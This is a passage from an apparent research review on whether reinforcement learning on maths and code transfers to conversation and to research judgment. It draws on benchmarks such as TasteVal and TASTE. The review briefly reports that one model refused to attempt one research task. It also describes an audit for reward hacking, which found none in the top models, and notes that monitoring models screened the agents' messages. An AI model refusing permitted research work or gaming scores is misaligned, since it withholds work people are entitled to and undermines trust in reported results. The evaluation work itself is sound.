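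The index is less useful for the other four tests. Huan and colleagues report 79.6 for reinforcement learning and 68.6 for imitation, but their benchmark scores give 84 and 86, which puts imitation slightly ahead. Almost all of both values comes from the planning test, where the base model scored so low that any competent performance counts as a very large relative gain. Without that test, the index is about 15 for reinforcement learning and about zero for imitation. These figures summarize the rows above more fairly and suggest real but modest transfer from mathematics to programming and science.

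In reinforcement learning, the model learns from its own attempts, so training mostly shifts probability among things it was already inclined to write. In imitation, it learns from a larger model's text, and training makes that wording more probable, token by token, even where the smaller model would have written something different. Suppose the larger model's solutions often contain the word "Wait" before a correction. The smaller model learns to write "Wait" more often, and the habit can spread to tasks where it hinders the model.

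Huan and colleagues saw this in the models' outputs. They asked both trained models to write a resignation email and counted the tokens that the base model would have ranked differently. There were 14 after reinforcement learning and 158 after imitation, including many uses of "Wait" and "Alternatively". They also measured the overall change with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two models assign the same probabilities to every next token. On instruction-following tasks, the divergence from the base model was 0.019 after reinforcement learning and 0.283 for another copy that had imitated solutions without long reasoning.

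The 2026 conference version of *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* attributes the transfer specifically to on-policy training, in which a model learns from text it has just written. It reports that it doesn't matter whether the training signal comes from reinforcement learning or supervised learning.

This better explains why a model keeps its other abilities than why it gains new ones. If a model has picked up some research judgment from scientific papers, RLVR on code is less likely to damage that judgment than imitating another model's code. But small changes to the model's output outside the trained tasks also leave less room for big improvements there.

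### From checkable problems to conversation

All of the tests so far have right answers. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested open-ended conversation as well. They also separated the prompts a model practises on from the reward it gets for its answers, which usually change together.

In one experiment, researchers trained copies of a 4-billion-parameter base model, Qwen3-4B-Base, on 5,000 prompts each, with the same algorithm and number of steps. The prompts were competition mathematics, questions from several subjects with known answers, or ordinary chat requests, such as a teacher asking for help with a science project. For the first two kinds, the reward came from either a verifier or a reward model. Chat requests have no known answer, so only the reward model could score them.

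Two benchmarks measured conversational ability. AlpacaEval 2 has 805 instructions, and for each one another language model chooses between the trained model's response and one by GPT-4 Turbo. The score is the share of comparisons the trained model wins, corrected for judges' tendency to favour long answers. Arena-Hard works similarly, but it has 500 difficult requests and compares the trained model against an older version of GPT-4. MATH500 measured mathematics, and HumanEval measured programming.

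| Prompts and reward | MATH500 | HumanEval | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics, verifier | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics, reward model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Several subjects, verifier | 77.6 | 84.2 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Several subjects, reward model | 78.6 | 78.0 | 47.8 | 73.7 |
| Chat, reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

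The choice of training made little difference in mathematics and programming. The copy trained on chat requests, only 4.4% of which were about mathematics or statistics, scored 79.2% on MATH500, compared with 79.8% for the copy trained only on mathematics. The choice mattered a great deal in conversation. RLVR on mathematics raised the AlpacaEval score by 25.6 points, which is 45% of the 56.9-point gain from chat training. On Arena-Hard, it raised the score by 37.7 points, or 71% of the 52.9-point gain from chat training.

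Changing only the reward added 4.4 points on AlpacaEval with the mathematics prompts and 12.7 points with the questions from several subjects. The smaller gain on mathematics makes sense, because two correct solutions to a competition problem don't differ much in ways that a reader of chat answers would care about. So the reward model helped more when answers to the prompts could differ in quality beyond being right or wrong.

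More checkable data did not close the gap. Other researchers had trained General-Reasoner from the same base model on 46 times as many questions as the 5,000 mathematics problems used for RLVR. It scored 30.3% on AlpacaEval and 65.0% on Arena-Hard, about the same as the RLVR model. When Yin and colleagues added prompts to chat training, the AlpacaEval score rose from 34.8% with 1,000 prompts to 46.4% with 3,000 and 61.2% with 5,000, although the larger sets also meant more training steps.

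To check whether the judge's scores depended on length or style, Yin and colleagues corrected the Arena-Hard scores for length and formatting. The chat-trained copy still led the copy trained by RLVR on mathematics, 77.0% to 62.8%. A second judge model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, gave lower scores to all three copies it marked but still scored the chat-trained copy highest.

Some of this lead is to be expected, because the judge in the test does much the same job as the reward model, so the chat-trained copy had been trained on something close to the test. The result may therefore reflect the normal advantage of training on the task itself more than a failure of transfer. RLVR was still a poor substitute for that training, even with far more data.

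The two kinds of training also work well together. Yin and colleagues trained a copy first with RLVR on mathematics and then with the reward model on chat requests, and it reached 83.2% on MATH500 and 80.3% on Arena-Hard.

### How much of the gain is learning to answer at all?

Some of the improvement on open-ended requests may come from learning to give a usable answer, because a base model has not yet learned to answer questions. On Arena-Hard, the 4-billion-parameter base model hit the 4,096-token limit in 25.6% of its responses, compared with 3.2% after RLVR on mathematics. A judge will usually prefer an answer that ends to one that repeats itself until it hits the limit, regardless of content.

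The form of an answer can affect scores on checkable tasks just as strongly. Yin and colleagues also tested an 8-billion-parameter base model, which often wrote the characters for a line break as visible text in its programs, so the programs wouldn't run. When they corrected this automatically, its score on MBPP rose from 9.8% to 43.1% without any training. Even then, it passed only 32.9% of the HumanEval exercises, far fewer than the smaller base model. After RLVR on mathematics it passed 87.2%, but much of that gain is probably not new programming skill.

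They did check for this problem in the mathematics results, by having another model sort the wrong answers on MATH500 into reasoning errors and format errors. RLVR had mainly reduced the reasoning errors, from 26.6% of all answers to 19.6%. But they counted an answer as a reasoning error if it repeated itself endlessly or merely restated the problem, so some of the reasoning errors that disappeared may have been failures to answer properly.

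Yin and colleagues repeated the experiment with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, an instruction-tuned model. This is a better test because the model could already answer prompts before RLVR. The table shows, for each starting model, the share of the gain from chat training that RLVR on mathematics recovered.

| Starting model | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 45% | 71% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 43% | 59% |
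| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 17% | 6% |

RLVR on mathematics raised the Llama model's AlpacaEval score from 20.8% to 23.3% and its Arena-Hard score from 26.0% to 27.2%, whereas chat training raised them to 35.1% and 45.9%. The programming gain also nearly disappeared on HumanEval, where RLVR on mathematics raised the Llama model's score from 54.9% to 56.7%. This suggests that most of the apparent transfer from mathematics to conversation came from the base model learning to answer in a usable form.

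The Llama model also gained less in mathematics, 3.2 points on MATH500 compared with 8.2 for Qwen3-4B-Base, so it had less to transfer. That probably doesn't fully explain its smaller AlpacaEval gain, which would have been about 10 points rather than 2.5 if it had shrunk in the same proportion. But the two models come from different families, and nobody can say exactly how much of Qwen's 25.6-point AlpacaEval gain came from form and how much from better thinking. Running the same experiment on an instruction-tuned Qwen model would narrow the estimate.

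An instruction-tuned model is not a perfect safeguard either. When Hu and colleagues trained the same Llama model on mathematics, its score on medical exam questions rose from 20.1% to 53.5%. It can't have learned that much medicine from mathematics problems, so either the training helped it use knowledge it already had, or it had previously been giving answers in a form that the marking program did not recognise.

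The timing of the gains doesn't settle the question either. A third of the way through RLVR on mathematics, Qwen3-4B-Base had already reached 27.2% on AlpacaEval, close to its final 29.9%. This early jump and plateau are consistent with the model having mostly learned to answer properly, as one would expect in that case, but its MATH500 score followed the same pattern, reaching 78.4% by then and 79.8% at the end.

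Comparing trained copies with each other, rather than with the untrained base model, avoids much of this problem because all the copies have learned to give an answer. In that comparison, the RLVR-trained model matched the chat-trained model in mathematics but scored more than 30 points lower on AlpacaEval. Cheng and colleagues tried to address the problem by training each copy until its scores levelled off, but they still measured gains from the untrained base model. The 5.9 points that code training added in mathematics may therefore include the benefit of learning how to present an answer. Training on logic puzzles added 5.8 points, so code training had almost no advantage over puzzles on this test.

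### From better answers to better research

Apart from the Llama runs, all of the controlled experiments in the four studies started from a version of Qwen. Hu and colleagues used a Qwen model that had been retrained on R1's answers. Cheng and colleagues cite earlier work in which even random or deliberately wrong rewards improved Qwen models, with much weaker effects in other model families. Experiments on Qwen may therefore exaggerate how much a model learns from a reward and how far the benefits spread.

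The models were also small, with between 1.5 and 32 billion parameters, and their training was short. The runs by Yin and colleagues took about three hours each on a single machine with eight processors. Larger models might transfer more because they contain more knowledge that training could bring out. Hu and colleagues found no such trend among public models of different sizes, but they compared only a few families, and the developers of one family used a different starting model for the larger version.

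In Yin and colleagues' experiments, each model gave a single response of limited length, without tools. Training on long coding tasks, which involve many rounds of debugging, might still transfer better.

Chat quality is also an imperfect proxy for research judgment. A proposal can read well and still rest on a confounded experiment, and RLVR could improve a model's choice of controls without improving its prose. The weak transfer to conversation therefore makes it less likely that RLVR improves all of a model's abilities, but it isn't direct evidence that research judgment stays the same.

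None of the four studies trains a model on code and then tests how well it designs experiments or interprets results. A direct test could start with an instruction-tuned model that has read nothing about a set of recent experiments. Researchers would train one copy on coding tasks with unit tests, and a second copy for just as long on tasks that teach it only to answer clearly and completely. Both copies would then choose between possible designs for each experiment and predict its result, and the researchers would compare their answers with what happened. If the first copy did better, formatting could not easily explain the difference. The test would need many experiments to detect a small improvement. With 100 independent choices, the standard error is about 5 percentage points, which is as large as the gap between guessing and picking the better of two designs 55% of the time.

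## Can models design experiments and read the results when the goal is fixed?

On small machine-learning problems with a clear numerical goal, the best models now design experiments about as well as human experts, and possibly better. Most of the evidence comes from one benchmark, *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), which gave human experts and 20 models released between 2023 and 2026 the same research problems. A separate agent wrote all the code so that programming skill wouldn't affect the comparison. The benchmark tested finished models, so its results show how good their experimental judgment has become but not which kind of training improved it.

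### A researcher that never writes code

TasteVal splits the work between two agents. The Researcher, which is the model or person under test, decides what to try. The Coder, which is always Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, does the programming and isn't told whether it is working for a model or a person. Each experiment goes like this:

1. The Researcher reads the task, the training data and the validation data, and describes an experiment in words.
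2. A monitoring model checks the description. It rejects descriptions that contain code, and also those so vague that the Coder would have to make research decisions itself.
3. The Coder implements the description exactly and runs it on one H100, a processor that Nvidia makes for AI work.
4. The Coder scores the result on the validation data and on hidden test data, then writes a report. A second monitor checks that the report contains no test scores, interpretations or suggestions.
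5. The Researcher reads the report, including the validation score, and designs the next experiment.

The eight tasks involve text or images. They include choosing data for pretraining, fine-tuning models, predicting human preferences and making a model resist adversarial prompts. Jaffe and Sherburn keep the details secret so that solutions don't end up in training data, but they published one task they wrote but didn't use.

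In that task, the Researcher chooses 500 million tokens of training text from a nine-language pool of about 5 billion. The Coder trains a small language model on the selection, and the score is its average error across the languages. Every language counts equally, although the pool has 1.47 billion tokens of Chinese and only 12 million of Zulu. Giving each language an equal share, about 55.5 million tokens, would mean repeating the Zulu text more than four times. The Researcher has to find out whether that much repetition still helps, how much spam to filter out, and in what order to present the texts. None of this requires writing code, but each experiment uses some of the budget.

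The Researcher can't look at the code or inspect a failed run directly, so dividing the work could have put models at a disadvantage. To check, Jaffe and Sherburn had Opus 4.8 do the whole job alone. It did about as well as when it directed a separate Coder, with a ratio of 1.05 between the two arrangements (95% confidence interval 0.69 to 1.67). They found no sign that the split makes models look less capable than they are, though the interval is wide enough to include a moderate effect in either direction.

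The split might also favour models over people, since instructions for a model may be easier for another model to write. In the best human runs, the monitor rejected an average of 5.6 descriptions per run, compared with 0.5 for Claude Opus 5.5. Most of the rejected human descriptions were too vague. But rejections used no processor time, and they became much rarer as the experts got used to the system.

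### Measuring judgment in hours of computing

Each run has a budget of 40 H100 hours and 120 hours of wall-clock time. Only hours when the GPU is busy count towards the 40, so the time a model spends thinking between experiments counts only towards the 120. The model runs one experiment at a time.

Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at organisations including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. They paid each one to read up on the relevant field for 4 to 16 hours beforehand, and did not let them use AI to design experiments or interpret results. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the expert baseline.

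The main measure is the compute multiplier, which is the experimental compute the expert needs to reach a score divided by the compute the model needs to reach the same score. If the expert reaches a final score after 40 hours of compute and the model reaches that score after 20, the multiplier is 40/20 = 2. If the model reaches its final score after 40 hours and the expert reaches that score after 10, the multiplier is 10/40 = 0.25.

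The multipliers are then averaged geometrically, first over six runs of each task and then over the tasks. A model that is four times as efficient as the expert on one task and a quarter as efficient on another gets an average of 1, whereas an ordinary average would give it 2.1.

A direct comparison with the expert works only for models about as skilled as the expert. Once a model has passed the expert's best score, the multiplier depends only on how quickly it reached that score, so any later progress isn't counted. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore compare the newest models with Opus 5.0 and the oldest with GPT-4, then convert the results into expert units. If a model needed half as much compute as Opus 5.0, and Opus 5.0 were 1.2 times as efficient as the expert, the model's multiplier would be 2.4. The conversion adds uncertainty because the ratio between two references varies up to ninefold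 from task to task.

They also report a performance multiplier, which ignores compute and compares only final scores. It is

(model's score − naive score) / (expert's score − naive score)

where the naive score comes from a deliberately simple solution. If the naive solution has an error of 4.0, the expert 3.0 and the model 2.9, the performance multiplier is (2.9 − 4.0)/(3.0 − 4.0) = 1.1.

### The best models pass the experts

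| Researcher | Compute multiplier (95% interval) | Performance multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | 2.30 (1.15–4.37) | 1.14 |
| Fable 5.1 | 1.72 (0.75–3.70) | 1.09 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 (0.77–3.02) | 1.13 |
| Opus 5.0 | 1.29 (0.69–2.33) | 1.11 |
| Best expert on each task | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.84 (0.45–1.78) | 1.01 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.59 (0.31–1.09) | 0.92 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.28 (0.16–0.54) | 0.70 |
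| GPT-5 | 0.12 (0.06–0.21) | 0.53 |
| o1 | 0.07 (0.03–0.14) | 0.22 |
| GPT-4 | 0.03 (0.01–0.08) | 0.22 |

The experts matched o1's 40-hour result in less than three hours, about 7% of the budget. Opus 5.5, however, outperformed the experts. An audit of every run found no reward hacking in the final submissions of the four best models, so cheating doesn't explain their scores.

The intervals are wide because there are only eight tasks and the multipliers often differ between tasks by orders of magnitude. Opus 5.5 is the only model in the table whose whole interval lies above 1. Its multiplier is also the highest of 20 results, so luck may have contributed a little. It refused to attempt one task, but its multiplier was almost the same, 2.25, when Jaffe and Sherburn scored all the results on the other seven. They are more confident in the overall trend than in any one model's position.

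The comparison favors the experts in one respect. The expert baseline is the best of an average of three attempts per task (24 runs on eight tasks), while a model's score is the average of its attempts. The models were also much cheaper. A run by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, and a run by an expert cost $9,123, mostly in salary.

However, Exame's *IA pode começar a melhorar a si mesma antes do esperado* (2026), a Brazilian news report on the benchmark, cautions that the experts may not represent the most experienced researchers. They also worked without the AI tools that many researchers now use. The result is therefore evidence of how models compare with capable specialists on a 40-hour problem, but weaker evidence of how they compare with the people who run research programmes.

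### Why one measure doubles every 3 months and the other every 14.6

Until December 2025, the compute multiplier of the best available models doubled every 14.0 months. Since then it has doubled every 3.0 months, with a 95% interval of 1.7 to 5.0 months. NDTV's *AI Could Start Improving Itself By 2027* (2026) reports that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, now thinks self-improving AI is more likely in 2027 than in 2028, partly because of this trend. But the performance multiplier has doubled only every 14.6 months over the whole period, with no significant acceleration.

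Both trends can hold because early experiments usually improve the score much more than later ones. Near the expert's final score, even a slight improvement takes many hours of computing.

Suppose an expert's score is 0.50 after 5 hours, 0.70 after 10, 0.85 after 20 and 1.00 after 40. The table shows four generations of models that have these scores after 40 hours.

| Model's final score | Hours the expert needed for that score | Compute multiplier |
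|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5 | 0.125 |
| 0.70 | 10 | 0.25 |
| 0.85 | 20 | 0.5 |
| 1.00 | 40 | 1 |

The compute multiplier doubles from each generation to the next, while the final score rises by 40%, then 21%, then 18%. If final scores grow at a steady rate, doubling every 14.6 months, those three steps take about 7.1, 4.1 and 3.4 months, so the compute multiplier doubles faster each time.

The published results follow a similar pattern. Each doubling of the compute multiplier came with a final score about 40% higher between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, but only about 17% higher between GPT-5.2 and Opus 5.5. If the score doubles steadily every 14.6 months, a 17% gain takes about 3.4 months, close to the multiplier's measured doubling time of 3.0 months.

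The same arithmetic would put the earlier doubling time at about 7 months, well below the measured 14.0, so the shape of the curve may not explain the whole change. Final scores may also have accelerated slightly. Jaffe and Sherburn looked for a break in that trend and again found that the most likely date was the release of GPT-5.2, but a break that large would appear by chance about 12% of the time.

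The 3.0-month figure was stable under changes to the method, such as comparing every model directly with the experts or leaving out the two newest models. Cutting the runs off earlier made it longer, as one would expect if steeper progress makes each hour's difference worth less, but it stayed within the original interval for budgets of 10 hours or more.

The rapid trend therefore fairly describes how much computing time better judgment saves on these tasks. It doesn't mean the solutions become twice as good every three months. On a problem where scores keep rising steadily with more computing, the same improvement would give a smaller compute multiplier.

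The saving is also in time, not hardware. With a multiplier of 2, a Researcher can reach the same score in half the time on the same processor. Doubling the number of processors isn't equivalent, because a longer run gives the Researcher more chances to learn from one result before choosing the next experiment.

### Which improvements are real?

Jaffe and Sherburn read transcripts of the runs and found that models were worse than the experts at deciding whether a result was significant. In the strongest human runs, the expert used the first experiment to measure how much scores vary between identical runs, then ignored any single-run improvement smaller than this variation. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a new random seed, the number that determines the chance elements of a training run.

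Fable 5.1 also tended to bundle several training runs into one experiment, whereas the experts usually changed one thing at a time. A bundled experiment is hard to stop when one part starts to fail, and its results are harder to interpret. In the best human runs, experts proposed about 49 experiments on average and cancelled 5.4 of them midway. Opus 5.5 proposed about 24 and cancelled 1.6, and GPT-6 Astra proposed about 25 and cancelled 0.1.

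Models may beat the experts partly because TasteVal penalises these habits only lightly. In the published example, the Coder scores the submitted network on the test data rather than training a new one from the same recipe, so a lucky network keeps its advantage. The Researcher loses out only if it mistakes the luck for a real improvement and builds later experiments on it.

The tasks were also designed to have little scoring noise, so mistakes about statistical significance matter less than they would in much of research. A model could therefore beat the experts on these tasks and still be worse than them at judging whether a published improvement would replicate.

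Better habits may come partly from giving a model more time to think. Jaffe and Sherburn ran Opus 5.0 at three levels of reasoning effort, and its compute multiplier rose from 0.58 to 0.97 to 1.29. In another version, they didn't let it sit idle between experiments until it had written 200,000 tokens or the current experiment had finished. It then often wrote numerical predictions in advance and listed the conditions under which it would stop an experiment. It cancelled 3.4 experiments per run, compared with 1.3 in the standard version at the highest effort.

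On the six tasks used for this comparison, the extra thinking made Opus 5.0 about 1.38 times as efficient, but the interval of 0.86 to 2.18 is consistent with no improvement. It also raised the total cost by 53%. The more informative result is that the model could already state predictions and stopping rules but seldom did so. This fits the view that a model can be capable of good research habits without using them by default.

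### Predicting a result before the experiment

A researcher who can predict an experiment's outcome can skip it and save the budget for experiments with uncertain results. Jaffe and Sherburn tested this ability separately, using 1,173 experiments from 120 earlier runs on four of the tasks. A model read the description of the task and the experiment, along with the earlier experiments in the same run and their scores, and then predicted the new validation score.

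They divided each error by the average change between consecutive scores earlier in that run. If the score had typically moved by 0.04 from one experiment to the next, and the model predicted 0.62 when the result was 0.64, the scaled error would be 0.02/0.04 = 0.5. They capped the scaled error at 2 so that a few disastrous experiments couldn't dominate the average.

Predicting that the score will be the same as last time gives an average scaled error of 0.608. Perfect prediction is impossible because identical experiments give slightly different results. Jaffe and Sherburn reran 24 experiments nine times each and estimated that the error can't fall below about 0.211. The best models have closed about half of the gap between these values, so their error is roughly 0.41.

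Always predicting the best score so far gives an error of 0.561, which closes 12% of the gap without any understanding of the experiment. But the lower limit is probably too low, because it leaves out the variation from the Coder implementing the same description in different ways. Models may therefore be somewhat closer to the real limit than they appear.

The average error has fallen by only about 0.05 a year since GPT-4 Turbo. If the trend continued, models would close 90% of the gap around October 2030. So models became far more efficient experimenters in 2026 without getting comparably better at predicting scores. They may have improved more at choosing what to try next, or at building on what worked. Researchers also don't usually need to predict an exact score, since knowing which of two experiments will do better is often enough.

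### When the model can't see the score

In the standard tasks, the Researcher sees a validation score after every submission, and the validation data closely resembles the test data. Research rarely provides such a good measure of progress, so researchers have to create their own. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore wrote harder versions of four tasks. In these, the Researcher had no validation data or scores, and knew that a hidden score existed but not how it was calculated.

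| Model | Compute multiplier with the score visible | With the score hidden | Share that remained (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.0 | 1.12 | 0.54 | 49% (19–104%) |
| Opus 4.5 | 0.14 | 0.057 | 40% (13–110%) |

Hiding the score roughly halved both models' compute multipliers, but with only four tasks, neither drop is statistically significant. The experts could see the score and would presumably have done worse without it too, so 0.54 underestimates how Opus 5.0 would compare with experts on equal terms.

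Both models created their own tests in almost every run. Opus 4.5 usually set aside some of its training data, and its scores on that data often predicted the hidden score poorly. Opus 5.0 often looked for public datasets that resembled its guess at the hidden data. That is sensible experimental judgment, because a test is useful only if it resembles the situation that matters. It suggests that Opus 5.0 is better at building tests as well as at raising scores. But both models lost a similar share of their efficiency, so the experiment gives no sign that Opus 5.0 depends less on having a score.

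### Is this research or optimisation?

TasteVal rewards a Researcher for raising a number, so good results could reflect skill at optimisation more than skill at research. These skills largely overlap in AI development, where much of the work is improving a model on some measure, but they differ when the aim is to understand something. *TastyBench* describes good experimental design as finding experiments that precisely distinguish between hypotheses. On TasteVal, ruling out an explanation is valuable only if it leads to a higher score later, and an experiment that raises the score is valuable even if nobody learns why it worked.

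The student who wants to know whether ordering texts by length helps a model learn has to hold everything else constant, even where a change would lower the error. If she only wanted the lowest error rate, she could change the order, the learning rate and the filtering of bad texts together and keep the best combination. Fable 5.1's tendency to test several things at once therefore does little harm when only the final score matters, but a lot when the question is about causes.

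Jaffe and Sherburn largely accept that the progress so far has been of the optimising kind. They describe it as "shallow and moderate optimization", meaning better tuning of settings and moderately difficult adaptations of known methods. To check for new ideas, they had another model, Fable 5.0, search the literature and sort 540 final submissions into four classes:

- Tuned submissions follow an existing recipe and adjust its settings.
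- Composed submissions combine several published methods, each used essentially as published.
- Modified submissions change the structure of at least one published method.
- Invented submissions contain at least one structural element that doesn't exist in the literature.

None of the 540 submissions was Invented, and neither were any of about 1,600 other experiments, including failed ones, from the most efficient tenth of runs. Most submissions from the less efficient runs were Tuned, while most from runs with at least half the expert's efficiency were Composed. Before GPT-5.6 Sol, no model had more than one Modified submission in 30. Better results therefore came with more ambitious use of existing ideas.

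But none of the experts' submissions was classed as Invented either; 20% were Tuned, 72% Composed and 8% Modified. With forty hours on one processor and a score to improve, there may be little reason to invent anything when a good combination of known methods will do. The human sample is also small. If experts invented something in one run out of twenty, a sample of 24 runs would still have about a 30% chance of containing no inventions. The analysis is therefore good evidence that models can match experts on these tasks without inventing anything, but we can't infer much from it about whether they could invent something when a problem required it.

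The tasks also differ from work at leading AI companies in scale and tidiness. Each runs on a single processor, typically takes less than ten minutes to score, and involves no real-time coordination with other agents. Jaffe and Sherburn gave their tasks an average of 7.5 on a messiness scale from METR, an organisation that tests AI agents, compared with about 3.7 for an earlier set of METR's own tasks. But they point out that the kinds of mess their tasks lack are among the most important for frontier research. Opus 5.5 came first on TasteVal, yet Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model says it "remains far from substituting for our research scientists and engineers". These findings are compatible, since a research job includes much more than improving a given score within a week.

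Other limits of the benchmark may make models look weaker than they are. Jaffe and Sherburn spent little effort looking for the best prompts and tools for each model, and they note that models could probably do better with a budget comparable to the experts', which was more than $9,000 per run.

The improvement may not come from transfer, because a developer could turn problems like these into RLVR tasks by rewarding a model for its final test score. Jaffe and Sherburn think AI companies may not yet be training for experimental judgment directly. If so, the trend could be a by-product of general progress, and coding practice is only one possible source of that progress.

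TasteVal also gives every Researcher its problem, so it doesn't test problem choice. Forecasts that extend its trend to all research judgment have to assume that problem choice improves just as fast, and models still seem to be behind people at choosing problems. In *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time about which of two AI safety proposals was better, compared with an estimated 77% for other human researchers.

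## Can models tell which research questions and proposals are worth pursuing?

Current models can propose many sensible experiments, but no test has yet shown that they pick the best ones as well as experienced researchers do. This ability is harder to measure than performance on TasteVal, where every Researcher got a fixed problem and a score to improve. Nobody has an answer key for the worth of a research question, so each test uses a substitute, such as experts' preferences, later publications or the results of finished experiments.

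### Choosing between two proposals

In TASTE, a model reads two proposals for AI safety research and predicts which one an experienced researcher preferred. To create the proposals, Baig and colleagues started with 93 existing ones, which full-time researchers had written for a four-month fellowship. Claude Opus 4.6 inferred questions that might have motivated them. One question was what research would help if defences against malicious prompts did well on a benchmark but failed against new attacks after release. Opus 4.6 then wrote 135 new proposals to answer 45 such questions.

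Ten safety researchers, with between six months and four years of experience, marked the proposals in three steps:

1. Four researchers read the three proposals for a question on their own, scored each from 1 to 5 and said how confident they were.
2. They split into two pairs, and each pair discussed its disagreements.
3. Each researcher revised their scores.

Baig and colleagues then compared researchers from different pairs, who had not discussed the proposals with each other. These researchers preferred the same proposal 53% of the time before the discussions and 49% after, both close to the 50% expected by chance. Agreement was clearly better than chance, at 68%, only for judgments that researchers made after a discussion and with strong confidence. Fewer than a fifth of the comparisons met both conditions.

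The benchmark uses only these confident judgments, and only when the researcher's scores for the two proposals differed by at least 2 points. It limits each proposal to ten pairs because one would otherwise have appeared in 40 of 166, and this left 92 proposal pairs. Scores from researchers in the other discussion pair agreed with the benchmark's labels 77% of the time, which is the estimate of human performance. Baig and colleagues found 83% agreement on the 50 proposal pairs where a single other researcher had scored both proposals.

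The 19 models tested scored between 41% and 60%, with Fable 5 at the top. Random guessing would score 50%, and each model's margin of error is about 10 points. If all 19 had guessed on the 92 pairs, the best would have scored about 60% on average and the worst about 40%, so the order of the models means little. Fable 5's result is probably not pure luck, because its score rose from 48% to 60% when it reasoned for longer. With longer reasoning, its score also rose from 46% to 58% in a version where it scored one proposal at a time, although both versions use the same pairs. The 17-point gap between Fable 5 and the researchers is probably real too, at about two and a half standard errors, but the evidence is weaker than that figure suggests because many pairs share a proposal.

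On TASTE, Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, even though both are among the leading models on tests of long tasks with tools. On TasteVal, Opus 5 was slightly more efficient than the human experts. If training on coding tasks improved every part of research judgment, strong coding models would probably do better on TASTE. But TASTE is too small to rule out a modest improvement, and like TasteVal it compares only finished models. In reply to readers' comments, Baig and colleagues say it is uncertain how well taste learned on easily checked research carries over to research that is hard to check.

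Models misjudge proposals partly because they give too much weight to how well a proposal answers the question. Baig and colleagues found that they did this although the instructions told them not to. Fable 5 agreed with the researchers on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. If its overall score of 60% comes from the same runs, it agreed on only about a quarter of the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same question. That is worse than guessing, so the model was probably applying a wrong rule to those pairs. Removing the question raised the models' accuracy on these pairs by 17 points. Training that rewards a model for doing exactly what a task asks might encourage models to focus too much on the question, but TASTE can't show where the habit came from.

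Models were also inconsistent. Swapping the order of two proposals changed a model's stated probability by as much as 25 percentage points. Examples of earlier judgments helped some models, but their explanations suggest they often used the examples to work out which techniques particular researchers liked.

Some readers objected that the researchers could talk to each other while the models could not. Baig and colleagues replied that a good reasoning model should be able to use its thinking time better than in a staged discussion, but they accepted that it might be fairer to conclude that models do worse than pairs of researchers who have discussed the proposal. The researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, including the discussion, so the labels reflect fairly quick impressions.

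*Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) tested models against authors' own plans instead of outside opinions. The study gave eight models the goal and results of a machine-learning project and two possible next steps, one from the project paper's remarks on future work and the other from a similar paper. For a project on agents that search biomedical papers, the choice was between letting the agents follow citations, which the project's paper had suggested, and having human experts approve the agents' decisions.

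The models chose the authors' step in both orders in 45% to 67.5% of the 80 pairs, where guessing would give 25%. In a small pilot, ten people chose it 61% of the time, but they saw each pair in only one order, so guessing would give 50%. A rule that always picked the step whose text was more similar to the project description would have matched the authors on 80% of pairs, so even a high score would not prove good judgment. Trehan and Chopra don't treat the other choices as errors. In 24 of the 80 pairs, at least four of the eight models consistently preferred the step the authors did not suggest. The models may share a bias, or they may sometimes have picked the better step, since authors have reasons not to publish their best ideas.

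### Do promising ideas survive the experiment?

An expert who prefers one proposal to another is partly predicting how the experiments will turn out. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) tested such predictions in *The Ideation–Execution Gap* by having researchers carry out proposed ideas. In their earlier study, reviewers had rated ideas from an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet as more novel than ideas from human experts. For the new study, they recruited 43 researchers and randomly assigned each an idea on a familiar topic, without saying whether it came from the agent (24 ideas) or an expert (19 ideas).

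Each researcher spent about 100 hours on the experiments and wrote a short paper, and other experts reviewed the papers without knowing the source of the ideas. The scores are out of 10.

| Score | Experts' ideas, before | Experts' ideas, after | Model's ideas, before | Model's ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
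| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

All four scores fell significantly more for the model's ideas than for the experts' ideas. The model's ideas finished slightly behind, but with only 43 projects, that difference could be due to chance. The study is therefore good evidence that the model's initial advantage disappeared, but not that its ideas were worse.

Before the experiments, reviewers often praised an idea on the assumption that its method would work. Afterwards, they could see when the method barely beat a simple alternative, and they also noticed missing comparisons and heavy computing requirements. Some of the model's ideas were also impractical. Six called for people to rate the results, and the researchers replaced these ratings with automatic scoring to save time and money. Leaving out those six did not change the conclusions.

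Scores given before the experiments mostly correlated only weakly with scores given afterwards. Among the AI agent's ideas, those rated more exciting beforehand tended to be rated less exciting afterwards. Expert opinion on untested proposals, which TASTE measures, is therefore a doubtful guide to which proposals will succeed. But all the ideas were new ways of prompting a language model, and the agent used a model from 2024.

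Kanke (2026), in *rTaste*, also had every idea carried out, but with current models and without human researchers. The procedure went like this:

1. A model read a paper on language processing that had appeared in August or September 2026, along with its code, and proposed five small experiments that might lead to a larger study.
2. For each experiment, it set a threshold for the result and estimated the probability of passing it. It also ranked the five from most to least worth pursuing.
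3. Another model implemented and ran all five, with up to 45 minutes for each on a single processor.
4. Three models audited the results, judging whether each experiment was sound and how valuable it was. Two models had already searched the literature for similar work.

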